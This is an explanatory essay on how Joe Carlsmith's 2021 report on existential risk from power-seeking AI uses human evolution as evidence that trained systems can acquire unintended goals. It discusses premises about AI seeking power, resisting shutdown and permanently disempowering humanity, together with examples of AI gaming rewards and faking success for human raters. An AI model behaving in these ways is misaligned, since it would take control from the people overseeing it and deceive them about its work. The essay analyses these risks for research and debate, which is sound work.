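# Human evolution in Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on existential risk from power-seeking AI

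## The 2021 report and its argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether advanced AI systems might permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would be one, and he thinks an unintended and permanent loss of control to machines would almost certainly be another. Part of his case draws on human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who want many other things. Carlsmith takes this as some evidence that developers could select AI systems for good behaviour and still get systems with the wrong goals. Other writers use evolution to argue for the opposite conclusion, on the grounds that humans want power because their ancestors gained by it and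 AI systems have no such ancestors.

Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then investigating several large questions about advanced AI, including when it might arrive. The views in the report are his own. The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving, according to Forethought's short profile *Joe Carlsmith*. Carlsmith left the organisation in late 2025 for the AI company Anthropic, where he works on the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. He made the report public in April 2021, estimating about a 5% chance of the catastrophe it describes, and raised his estimate to over 10% in May 2022. He wrote that he mainly hoped to lay out the arguments so that people could debate them productively, and that he cared less about the particular number.

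Much earlier writing, such as Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, emphasised sudden take-off, in which an AI improves itself very quickly and a single system or its owner comes to dominate the world. Carlsmith puts less weight on this. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), the reviewer Leopold Aschenbrenner suspected that the argument needed such a leap anyway, since competing AI systems would otherwise keep one another in check. Carlsmith replied with a toy example in which many powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, could hold one another back indefinitely while humans lost the ability to compete with any of them.

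Carlsmith also tries to avoid relying on utility maximisation, in which an agent scores every possible outcome and always picks the action with the highest expected score. Critics had objected that real AI systems might be nothing like this. He assigns a probability to each step of his argument so that readers who disagree can say where. He still regards the argument as a version of the old core worry, and names a 2020 analysis by the AI researcher Richard Ngo as the closest to his own.

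### The systems in question

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or political strategy. It plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Roughly, such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if people tried to turn it off, and would use that prediction in its plans.

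AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. A thermostat does not plan at all. An example of a full APS system would be an automated chief executive that runs a company better than any human could, plans several years ahead and understands what control of the company's bank accounts would allow it to do. Carlsmith allows that such an executive might consist of many smaller programs, none of which plans on its own.

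### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument runs as follows, with 2070 as the deadline throughout.

1. It will become possible, and affordable, to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that do seek it but look attractive enough to deploy.
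4. Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, with severe effects. Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. This power-seeking will grow, taken together, until practically all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in the second premise. If people will pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, then there are incentives in this sense to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table to burn. Similarly, developers might build systems that plan and are strategically aware because that is the cheapest way to get something else they want.

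Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability that all of them are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Human evolution is relevant mostly to the third premise.

### Alignment and power

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that arises from a problem with the system's objectives. This excludes failures of competence, such as a trading program that tries to make money but buys the wrong stock. He compares a misaligned system to an employee who steals from the company, rather than one who gives a poor presentation.

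Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour that consists of active efforts to gain or keep power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but during certain storms it supplies only one. This behaviour is misaligned and could do a lot of harm, but it is not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into outside computers to work out how to supply that one town better, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and will not try to keep that power when people intervene.

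Carlsmith then distinguishes two standards of safety. A system is fully PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if no physically possible input would lead it into misaligned power-seeking. It is practically PS-aligned if none of the inputs it will actually receive would do so. A bookkeeper who would embezzle if left alone with the passwords, but who is never left alone, meets only the second standard. "Inputs" here means information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, so rewriting the system's internals does not count as an input.

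The third premise is about the practical standard, which is easier to meet than it may sound because designers can work on the system's objectives, the situations it encounters, or both. But unlike full PS-alignment, the practical standard depends on people correctly predicting or controlling those situations.

The last part of the argument is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different objectives will tend to seek power because power helps with most objectives. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world both have reason to save money and stay alive. Carlsmith takes a list of such shared means from Bostrom: self-preservation, keeping one's present objectives, better cognitive abilities, better technology and more resources. He makes a narrower claim himself, that if an APS system is less than fully aligned, and some of its misaligned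 behaviour involves strategic planning towards problematic objectives, then by default one should expect it to seek power in misaligned ways on some inputs too. He presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false of the systems people actually build.

As a small-scale illustration, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams still learned to control objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with blocks, the seekers learned to bring up a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is thin evidence about APS systems, because it is unclear how far these agents planned and their trainers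 were not trying to discourage them from taking resources.

### Natural selection and gradient descent

Carlsmith bases his comparison between humans and AI on how each was produced, treating both processes as kinds of search. A search process generates candidates and keeps or discards them according to a measure called the selection criterion.

In natural selection, the candidates are organisms. They differ from one another, pass on some of their differences through their genes, and leave different numbers of offspring. Suppose one creature in a hundred carries a new genetic variant, each offspring copies one parent, and a carrier leaves five surviving offspring for every four that a non-carrier leaves. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a quarter every generation, and after thirty generations carriers make up about 89% of the population. Mutation keeps supplying new variants,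 most of them useless or harmful, and selection acts on each in the same way, which over millions of generations is enough to produce eyes and brains.

Natural selection acts on what organisms do, and its criterion is success at passing on genes. Genes that shape a brain will spread if the resulting behaviour leads, on average, to more copies of them, regardless of what the animal wants.

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Developers choose a second function, the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what they want. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. This slope is the gradient. Every weight moves a small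 step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

A network with a single weight, which multiplies its input, can be trained to output 6 when the input is 2. The weight starts at 1, so the output is 2 and the loss, if defined as the square of the error, is 16. The slope of the loss at that point is −16, so increasing the weight would reduce the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a large model means doing this to billions of weights at once, over an enormous number of examples.

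Natural selection acts on a population, while gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network in a calculated direction. But the loss, too, ordinarily measures outputs, and this similarity is what matters for Carlsmith's comparison. Two networks that produce the same outputs on every training example receive the same score, even if they compute those outputs quite differently. If the networks are advanced enough to have objectives, those objectives could also differ.

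### Where evolution comes in

Carlsmith discusses evolution at several points in the report, and not always to support concern about AI. In the background discussion (section 1.2.3), he first considers a popular argument that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so they should hesitate before building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI. In a footnote, however, he calls the similarity between evolution and current machine learning "somewhat sobering" on the question of whether that control will be adequate.

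Carlsmith returns to evolution when he asks whether future AI will plan, and it supports both answers. People plan, but the pressures that shaped human evolution may be very different from those that shape AI, so the human case could lead forecasters to expect too much planning (section 3.1). Carlsmith thinks predictions of the form "humans use this ability for the task, so AI will need it too" have a poor record. For the other side, he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in a footnote to section 3.3. Yudkowsky observes that natural selection does not plan, yet it optimised so hard for reproduction that it eventually produced organisms that do. Heavily optimised AI systems might therefore develop planning whether or not anyone wanted it.

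In section 4.2, Carlsmith answers the objection that human power-seeking is merely a product of evolutionary history. He replies that the case for instrumental convergence never depended on humans.

The main appeal to evolution comes in section 4.3.1.2, "Problems with search". Carlsmith has just discussed a more familiar problem, that designers may give a system an objective that only roughly matches what they want. Here he supposes that they have found a selection criterion that captures the intended behaviour perfectly. The resulting system may still care about something else, just as humans care about sex and status but mostly not about their genes. Of the report's passages on evolution, this is the only one that uses it as direct evidence that alignment will be hard, so it bears most on the third premise.

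### The reviews

Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of the report and sent every reviewer the same form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. It first asked them to summarize the argument briefly and identify any parts that seemed unclear, unreasonable or unconvincing. It then briefly restated each stage of the report, invited comments and asked for a rough probability for each premise. The instructions explained that even rough numbers were preferable to words such as "plausible" or "unlikely". A footnote suggested finding these numbers by comparing bets. Calling an event less than 10% likely means that one would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than win $10,000 if the event happens.

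The form contained no question about evolution, so reviewers who discussed it did so unprompted. If a reviewer didn't mention evolution, that is weak evidence that they accepted the comparison.

Carlsmith posted the first batch of reviews in December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with his own replies inserted into some of them, and added two more in 2022 and 2023. Twelve are now public, two of them anonymous. Another reviewer, an academic economist, declined to have their comments published. In the acknowledgments to the April 2021 draft, Carlsmith thanks two of the reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Nate Soares, for their input at earlier stages, so he had a chance to address some of their criticism before publishing the report.

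In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment, funded by Open Philanthropy, asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, about the report. They filled in nearly the same form, with one extra question on whether splitting an argument into many steps pushes the final estimate too low. They first answered separately, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and last revised their answers in May.

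## What the human example is meant to show

Carlsmith uses human evolution as an example when he discusses how designers might control an AI system's objectives. He thinks they can fail in two different ways. They may give the system an objective that differs from what they want, which he calls a problem with proxies. Or their measure of success may be exactly right, but a system that scores well on it may still have a different objective. He calls this a problem with search, and human evolution illustrates this second problem.

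### Proxies and search

A proxy objective correlates with what the designers want up to a point, but the two can diverge. People often make the mistake of rewarding a proxy when they set incentives for one another. Carlsmith mentions railway builders who were paid by the mile of track, which gave them a reason to lay track nobody needed, and a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. AI developers have made the same mistake. One team rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along a boat race course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another team trained a system to grasp an object by having people rate its attempts, and it learned to move its hand so that it only looked like it was grasping the object.

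Carlsmith accepts that such mistakes are generally easy to fix in weak systems, but he worries about them as systems become more capable. People's ratings are a good guide to behaviour as long as the raters can follow what the system is doing. A system that is too sophisticated to follow, or that can deceive the raters, could earn high ratings for behaviour they would reject if they understood it. Much of the value of advanced AI also lies in finding solutions nobody would have thought of, so designers will often be unable to foresee how a solution might satisfy the stated objective without giving them what they want.

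A better objective would have fixed the boat's behaviour, but it would not fix a problem with search, because in a search nobody writes an objective into the system directly. Designers test how candidates behave, keep the ones that score well, and get whatever objectives come with that behaviour. Breeding sheepdogs works the same way. A shepherd wants dogs that bring in the flock and breeds from those that do, so his selection criterion matches his aim. But he may get a dog that loves to circle and chase anything that moves. On the hill that dog still brings in the flock, but in town it tries to herd children and bicycles.

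The dog's love of chasing is a learned proxy, a goal that a system acquires because pursuing it scored well during selection, even though it differs from the selection criterion. Unlike a proxy objective, which designers choose and can check against what they meant, a learned proxy arises without anyone choosing it and may go unnoticed until the system meets a situation where it matters.

Carlsmith expects that a sufficiently intelligent system would often work out what its designers meant, but he doesn't think this solves the problem. Following a point made by the philosopher Toby Ord, he imagines agents that people train to get bananas, in an environment so complicated that the agents have to understand human beings. They might come to know exactly what people mean by good behaviour, perhaps better than people do, and behave well whenever someone rewards them with bananas, while still caring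 only about bananas.

### Where Carlsmith got the example

Carlsmith says the main inspiration for his discussion of search was *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes a thing's purpose, which is what someone has optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the thing itself optimises for. A bottle cap has a purpose, keeping water in the bottle, but no goal. A neural network has a purpose too, and it might also have a goal if training happens to produce a network that searches through possible plans for ones that score well on some objective of its own.

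The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and calls the training process that produced it the base optimizer. Each has an objective, and the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making these objectives agree inner alignment. Outer alignment is the task of making the base optimizer's objective agree with what the programmers intend. Carlsmith's problems with search roughly correspond to failures of inner alignment, and his problems with proxies to failures of outer alignment.

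Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to explain these terms. To a first approximation, they write, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is the number of copies of its genes that an organism helps pass on through its offspring and other relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, are not trying to do anything and just follow rules of thumb that selection has built into them. Human brains do pursue goals, which is why people can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. But people do not generally care how common their genes are, so when they do something new for their own reasons, the result may be very bad for their genetic fitness. One possible example in the paper is the decision not to have children.

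In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that the real situation with evolution is more complicated and that they do not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. They call it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and leave the serious arguments for later in the paper. They had also dropped "optimization daemons", an older name for learned optimizers. The name came out of discussions of humans and evolution, and they thought it encouraged people to imagine the systems as too human.

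Carlsmith borrows the example from Hubinger and colleagues without assuming the rest of their framework. They reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search for options scoring well on an objective explicitly represented inside them. It is debatable whether a human brain contains such a system. Carlsmith's APS systems only have to use a model of the world to plan in pursuit of objectives, which people plainly do.

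### The argument in steps

Carlsmith gives the human example in a single paragraph. Spelled out, and joined to what he says about machine learning a little later, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes.
2. It produced humans who want other things, such as sex, social status and freedom from injury, which went along with passing on genes.
3. Given new options, humans pursue these things in ways that do not pass on their genes. They use birth control, or stay childless to further their careers.
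4. So a search can select for a criterion and produce agents that do not pursue it.
5. Much of current machine learning also selects systems by an external criterion, with little direct control over their objectives.
6. So the same thing could happen with AI systems.

The first three steps are about humans, and anyone can check them against biology and everyday life, though "passing on genes" is a simplification. The fourth follows from them, because one case is enough to show that something is possible. The fifth is an observation about how developers work. The argument first relies on the analogy at the sixth step, which requires accepting that evolution and AI training are alike in whatever way caused the mismatch in humans.

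Evolution had no designer, so Carlsmith imagines one in order to treat it as a project that went wrong. He writes that someone who wanted to create agents that pass on their genes could run a training process similar to evolution and let the agents that failed to pass on their genes die out. The criterion would measure exactly what this person wanted, but the process would still produce creatures that use condoms. Carlsmith needs the imaginary designer to distinguish this example from the boat race, where the problem began with what the designers chose to reward.

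The second and third steps are easy to confuse, but one is about motives and the other is about behaviour. Suppose an early human can either find a mate, which brings 5 units of satisfaction and an average of 2 surviving children, or live alone, which brings 1 unit and no children. A person who cares only about satisfaction and a person who cares only about having children will both find a mate, so selection cannot favour one over the other. Now add a third option, finding a mate and using reliable contraception, which brings 6 units and no children. The person who cares about satisfaction will take it and the other will not. Their motives always differed, but nobody could have told this from their behaviour when there were only two options.

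Hubinger and colleagues call the AI version of the satisfaction-seeker "pseudo-aligned", meaning that its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not on all the data it might later receive. Such a system may look perfect in every test its designers run, provided the tests resemble the training.

Birth control is an imperfect example of the third step because limiting births can sometimes serve genetic fitness. A couple who raise two children well may have more grandchildren than a couple who have eight and can't feed them. Most people who have ever lived also knew nothing about genes, so they could hardly have made spreading them an explicit goal. Carlsmith later gave a better example in a reply to one of the reviews commissioned by Open Philanthropy, noting that many men could donate sperm but don't. A donor can have many children without raising any of them,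 so there is little trade-off between their number and their upbringing. Plenty of men know that donating would spread their genes and still aren't tempted to do it.

Carlsmith is more tentative about the comparison than about the facts about humans. He introduces the comparison with "Some think of human evolution as an example", citing Hubinger and colleagues, but then describes what humans want, and how they behave when they get the chance, without hedging. In his reply to the review, he goes further and calls the example empirical evidence.

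### How much one example can establish

Carlsmith uses this argument to claim only that a trained system can end up with the wrong goal, not that trained systems often will, or that they will by default unless developers take special measures. He says that how often such problems will arise is "an open empirical question". He gives reasons for taking the possibility seriously, mostly to do with proxies being easier to learn than the real criterion. But he also says that the best-performing systems might be the ones that care about the criterion for its own sake, especially once systems are sophisticated enough to understand it.

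Carlsmith thinks robust forms of practical PS-alignment seem harder to achieve if the available techniques search for systems that meet an external criterion than if designers could set the systems' objectives directly. This gives some support to his third premise, that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, though it doesn't establish how much harder.

Carlsmith uses the phrase "by default" in his claim about instrumental convergence, which assumes that a system has problematic objectives. Human evolution is evidence about whether a system would have such objectives in the first place. A reader who confuses the two points could easily think Carlsmith uses evolution to show that AI systems will turn against people unless someone prevents it, which is a much bolder argument than the one he makes.

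A commenter on Jacob Cannell's 2023 essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* drew similar distinctions. The commenter used evolution as an example of how a system trained with a given reward will not *necessarily* want that reward, but also of how it *can*, since somebody somewhere almost certainly understands genetic fitness and explicitly wants to maximise their own. The commenter thought the real dispute was how likely a trained system is to fail catastrophically if nobody makes a particular effort to align it. They refused to name a figure for learning algorithms in general, guessed about 50% for the kind they personally expected, and thought evolution too different from that kind to help much in estimating the number. They still found the human example useful for arguing with people who believe that this sort of misalignment is impossible.

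This seems about right, because a single case does little to settle the frequency. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a chance from very few trials, illustrates this. If an outcome has occurred in one trial out of one, the rule puts the chance of it in the next trial at (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or two in three. This estimate is weak support for "often" because it assumes that both trials are of the same kind and that the forecaster knows nothing else about them. Anyone who thinks evolution differs from AI training in important ways will reject that assumption, and therefore the estimate. Whether or not the estimate holds, the human example still shows that the mismatch is possible for some search process.

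### Are humans a success?

Cannell argues in his essay that people have been reading the human example backwards, and that evolution solved its alignment problem in the sense he cares about. He takes evolution's criterion to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species. By this measure, he says, humans score more than ten thousand times as high as one would expect of a typical species of great ape. Because he judges only by this score, it makes no difference to him that most people do not think about their genes when they eat or have sex.

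*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* also contains an argument from archaeology. If intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, Cannell reasons, researchers should have found traces of some that did, such as the ruined cities of clever dinosaurs or elephants. He also doubts that human motives have strayed so far from reproduction. People were telling one another to be fruitful and multiply thousands of years ago, and noble families were obsessed with their bloodlines. By his account, people have had something like condoms for at least 5,000 years, so contraception is not new.

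The absence of ruins is weak evidence because, as a critic pointed out in the discussion under the essay, there would also be none if species as intelligent as humans hardly ever evolve. Another difficulty, which Cannell himself notes, is that nobody would be here to discuss it if humans had stopped reproducing early on.

Much of the debate under the essay concerned whether he had the right criterion. Critics objected that natural selection favours genes whose share of the population is growing, not genes that exist in large numbers. A commenter called TekhneMakre illustrated the difference with a gene that helps its carriers relative to everyone else while making the whole species slightly worse off. Suppose that carriers always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but that the gene reduces everyone's offspring as it spreads, until each individual leaves only 0.9 on average. The ratio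 of carriers to non-carriers still grows by 5% every generation. Starting from 1% of the population, carriers will make up 99% of it after about 190 generations. The population is by then shrinking by roughly a tenth per generation. Fifty generations later it will have lost more than 99% of its members, so hardly any copies of the gene will be left, even though nearly every survivor carries it.

TekhneMakre added that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers when a species has room to expand. But the species soon fills the available space, and its members are then competing for shares again.

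Biologists do generally work with shares. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, describe the standard approach in population genetics, which tracks the proportions of different types and not their absolute numbers. In the simplest case, for organisms that reproduce asexually, the rule is:

expected share next generation = present share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness of the population)

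The fitness in this formula is relative fitness, which, as Smith and colleagues point out, cannot be compared across populations. That is awkward for Cannell, because his main evidence is a comparison between humans and other apes. Relative fitness can show that one human gene is doing better than another, but not that humans are doing ten thousand times better than gorillas.

Still, Cannell's critics cannot claim that relative fitness is the only correct measure of evolutionary success, because Smith and colleagues list its drawbacks too. In these models the modeller fixes the population size, so it never falls, however unfit the members become. This conflicts with the intuition that very low fitness should bring a species closer to extinction. Biologists also use absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring, and several measures of a lineage's long-run success. Smith and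 colleagues think that even in very simple models no single number captures everything that selection favours.

Cannell replied to his critics that the exact definition of failure hardly matters, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable one. If "failure" means extinction or something close to it, he is right so far, but Carlsmith's argument does not depend on humans being a failure in that sense. The argument's second step concerns what people want, so the number of people makes no difference to it. The third step says that people sometimes pass up chances to spread their genes, and they do, for example when men who could donate to a sperm bank choose not to. The size of the human population shows that these departures have not yet been ruinous for human genes, but it doesn't show that people are trying to spread them.

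Cannell's point is more relevant to how much harm a learned proxy would do. An AI system with slightly wrong goals might still do most of what its designers hoped for, and Cannell would consider that a triumph. Nate Soares, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, separates the two issues in *humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He hopes it is uncontroversial that people regularly trade off genetic fitness against other things they value. He also claims, which he admits is more controversial, that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, and Cannell's population figures are at best an argument against the second.

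Even a good overall score would not be enough for Carlsmith's purposes. A system could run a country's hospitals superbly for years and still fall short of practical PS-alignment if it then met a situation that led it to seek power. Another commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argued that evolution has similarly lost control over human genes. Their future now depends on people, who may decide to edit them or even to replace their own biological bodies with something that has no genes. A designer who had bred humans to spread DNA would find this alarming, however many humans there were.

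Cannell answered that predictions about the future are not evidence, and that the record so far is one of success. Others thought that selection would eventually correct the problem, because people who want large families will have more descendants. One of them noted that the world still averaged 2.3 children per woman, slightly more than the 2.1 or so that keep a population stable. The opposing camp replied that culture and technology now change much faster than genes, so people may transform or abandon their biology long before selection catches up. Neither side can settle this yet. Cannell is entitled to leave the worst scenarios out of the evidence, but he cannot infer from past success that it will continue when people have far more power over their own biology.

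### Would a single-minded drive have been worse?

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, accepts the facts about human motives but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He finds the analogy with evolution "only a little concerning". He says that when he considers moving to another country, he doesn't ask how the move would affect the spread of his genes, and he is not sure why this should worry anyone.

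Garfinkel asks the reader to imagine that evolution had inevitably given humans a single-minded drive to pass on their genes. He thinks this would be a reason to worry, because it would suggest that people have very little flexibility in shaping what AI systems want. The closest parallel would be AI systems that, given enough training, always developed a single-minded drive to pass on their own parameter values, or weights. Humans actually turned out to want a variety of other things, which Garfinkel finds more reassuring.

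Carlsmith replied that he did not think he had really understood the objection. He uses the human example to show that selecting a system for doing well on a criterion does not necessarily produce a system that tries to do well on it. Such a system may do badly on the criterion even when it could do better, like men who could donate to a sperm bank but never do. If humans had been single-minded about passing on their genes, Carlsmith would have concluded, unlike Garfinkel, that selecting for a criterion does produce systems that pursue it. He would find this comforting, as long as people could identify a criterion close enough to what they want, but the human example is evidence against that conclusion. He also saw no reason why single-minded humans would imply that machine-learning systems generally end up trying to pass on their own traits.

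The two men are asking different questions about the same pair of outcomes:

| | Can designers get goals other than self-copying? | Do selected systems pursue the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans want only to spread their genes** (imaginary) | Worrying: perhaps selection always leads to self-copying | Reassuring: it seems that they do |
| **Humans want sex, status and so on** (actual) | Reassuring: selection can lead to many different goals | Worrying: it seems that they need not |

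Garfinkel reads down the middle column and Carlsmith down the right-hand one. Both readings are possible because the selection criterion in evolution is self-copying. Humans who cared only about their genes would fit both the rule that selected systems pursue whatever criterion shaped them and the rule that selected systems try to copy themselves, whatever they were selected for. In AI training, the two rules lead to different predictions. Suppose developers train a system to translate accurately. Under the first rule, it would want to translate accurately, as the developers hoped. Under the second, it would want to preserve and spread its own parameters, and would treat translation as a way of doing so.

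Actual humans are evidence against both rules, so Garfinkel can be relieved and Carlsmith can be worried without contradicting each other. How much relief or worry is appropriate depends on how believable each rule was to begin with. A universal urge among trained systems to copy their own parameters was never very likely, so ruling it out is only a modest comfort. Evidence against the idea that a system will want what its developers reward matters more, because that idea is much more natural, and a developer who held it might think that finding the right reward was the whole problem.

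Garfinkel's point about flexibility counts against the view that selection drives all systems towards one particular bad goal. Human motives show that selection can produce many kinds of goals, but not that someone running the process could have chosen one in advance. Similarly, a potter whose kiln produces glazes in dozens of colours has more flexibility than one whose pots always come out brown, but may be no better at producing the blue that a customer ordered. To get blue reliably, the potter has to know what makes a glaze blue.

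### Systems made of many parts

Garfinkel also has a doubt about the comparison that depends on what advanced AI will look like. Most of the tasks Carlsmith has in mind, such as engineering, take more than one person. As Garfinkel points out in his review for Open Philanthropy, developing the International Space Station took a network of thousands of people with different skills, and many pieces of software. One huge neural network could in principle do all of that, but he would bet that AI will remain significantly modular, with many fairly distinct parts working together.

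If Garfinkel is right, the design and development of institutions may be a more useful guide than human evolution and human psychology. A serious failure might then depend mostly on how developers arranged for models to interact, and little on how they trained any one model. Carlsmith's discussions of proxies and search would be less relevant, or at least less relevant to the source of the danger. Garfinkel is also tentatively more optimistic about such a world. If power-seeking arose only from the interaction of many systems, he would find simple precautions, such as keeping humans involved at certain points, more promising than against a single system that seeks power on its own. He suggested that the report should deal mainly with relatively unified systems and treat highly modular ones as a secondary case.

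Carlsmith called this an important and useful point. He agreed that Google, for instance, is in some sense an agent but is not just a very big human, and that anyone who predicted its behaviour as if it were one would often be wrong. But he doubted that modularity would remove the problem with search. If developers need machine learning because they can't program basic cognitive tasks by hand, he argued, they will also find it harder to assemble complicated systems by hand, and much of the useful thinking will probably happen inside the modules. Each module would still be the product of a search, though developers might be able to keep the modules limited, for example by giving them only short-term goals, and then build the larger planning system out of these safer parts.

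Carlsmith was also reluctant to restrict the report to unified systems, because he did not want readers to decide that AI would be modular and ignore everything he had described. He thought modularity alone was not very important, since a neural network could turn out to have specialised parts and remain just as hard to understand. Modularity helps if it makes a system easier for people to understand or control.

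The disagreement is about where the selection happens. A company might connect a hundred trained models to form an automated engineering department. If the models have goals of their own, the lesson from human evolution applies to each of them separately. Whether it also applies to the department depends on how the company chose the arrangement. If its engineers worked out which model should report to which, and why, they have built something like an institution, and Garfinkel's comparison is the better one. If a program instead generated thousands of arrangements at random and kept the one that produced the best results, that would be another search, this time over whole departments, and nobody would have chosen what the winning department as a whole tends to pursue.

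## Why a trained system might learn the wrong goal

Carlsmith gives two other examples alongside human evolution. One is a computer simulation in which evolving agents grew so attached to trees that they starved. This simulation was actually run, but it resembles biological evolution more than modern AI training. The other example involves gradient descent but is only a thought experiment, in which designers train a program to get out of mazes and it learns to look for green arrows instead.

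### Starving in the trees

Carlsmith took the simulation from Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*, and says in a footnote that he had not looked into the experiments himself. The computer scientists Ackley and Littman ran them and reported the results in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). They put simulated agents in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in.

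Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into a movement, and the evaluation network turned the same information into a score for how good the agent's situation was. During the agent's life, the action network changed so that the agent became more likely to repeat movements that raised the score. The evaluation network stayed as the agent had inherited it. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), who rebuilt the experiment in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe the evaluation network as defining the agent's innate goals.

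An agent that happened to inherit a high score for being in a tree would learn to head for trees. Carnivores could not see it there, so it was more likely to survive and pass this liking on to its offspring. Carlsmith says the liking became so strong that agents past reproductive age starved to death to stay near the trees. Ackley called this "tree senility".

In a simplified example of how this could happen, an evaluation network gives an agent 3 points for being in a tree and up to 2 points for energy, in proportion to its reserves. An agent in a tree with 5% of its energy left scores 3.1. If it climbs down, its score drops to 0.1, so it learns to stay put. Even if it found a plant and filled its reserves completely, it would score only 2 on the ground, less than it scores while starving in the tree. The same network might work well for a young agent, as long as carnivores are the main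 danger and there are plants on the way from one tree to the next.

Tree senility is a weaker example than contraception, because selection cannot act on what an agent does after it can no longer reproduce. Such an agent leaves no fewer offspring if it starves in a tree, whereas people who use contraception give up children they could have had. But this depends on the rules of the simulated world. In the version that Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo built, agents can reproduce once they have enough energy, and the published settings include no age limit. Under those rules, an old agent whose love of trees kept it from climbing down to eat would give up offspring it could have had.

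It is also hard to know how common the behaviour was. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo complain that the original paper gives few of its settings and no code or statistical tests. They ran their own version 4,000 times for each kind of agent, for up to 2,000 steps, and measured how long the population lasted. Populations of neural agents lasted 1,075 steps on average with both learning and evolution, 1,015 with learning alone, and 837 with evolution alone, slightly less than the 864 steps for agents that moved at random. Inherited goals therefore helped a little, but only in agents that could also learn. These figures measure survival, not what the agents valued, so they aren't evidence for or against the story about the trees.

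### Following the arrow

Carlsmith credits the maze example to Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization. Developers use gradient descent to train a network to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The network might learn to find either the exit or the arrow. If it learns to find the arrow, it will go to the arrow even in a maze where the arrow is somewhere other than the exit.

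Suppose each of 1,000 training mazes has an arrow at the exit. A network that seeks the exit and a network that seeks the arrow make the same moves in all of them, so gradient descent has no slope to follow from one to the other. Further training on similar mazes will make either network faster without changing its goal.

If the arrow were in the wrong place in ten of the mazes, the arrow-seeker would fail 1% of the time, and gradient descent would push against arrow-seeking. But the designers would have to think of moving the arrow. If the exit is also always on the outer wall and in the brightest part of the maze, moving the arrow won't correct a network that looks for the outer wall or for light.

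The arrow-seeker is still skilled in the new maze, even though its goal is wrong. It can plan a route, avoid dead ends and arrive quickly. A network that got lost would be useless, but it would not be pursuing anything. The example is relevant to APS systems because they too could plan very competently towards an objective that nobody intended.

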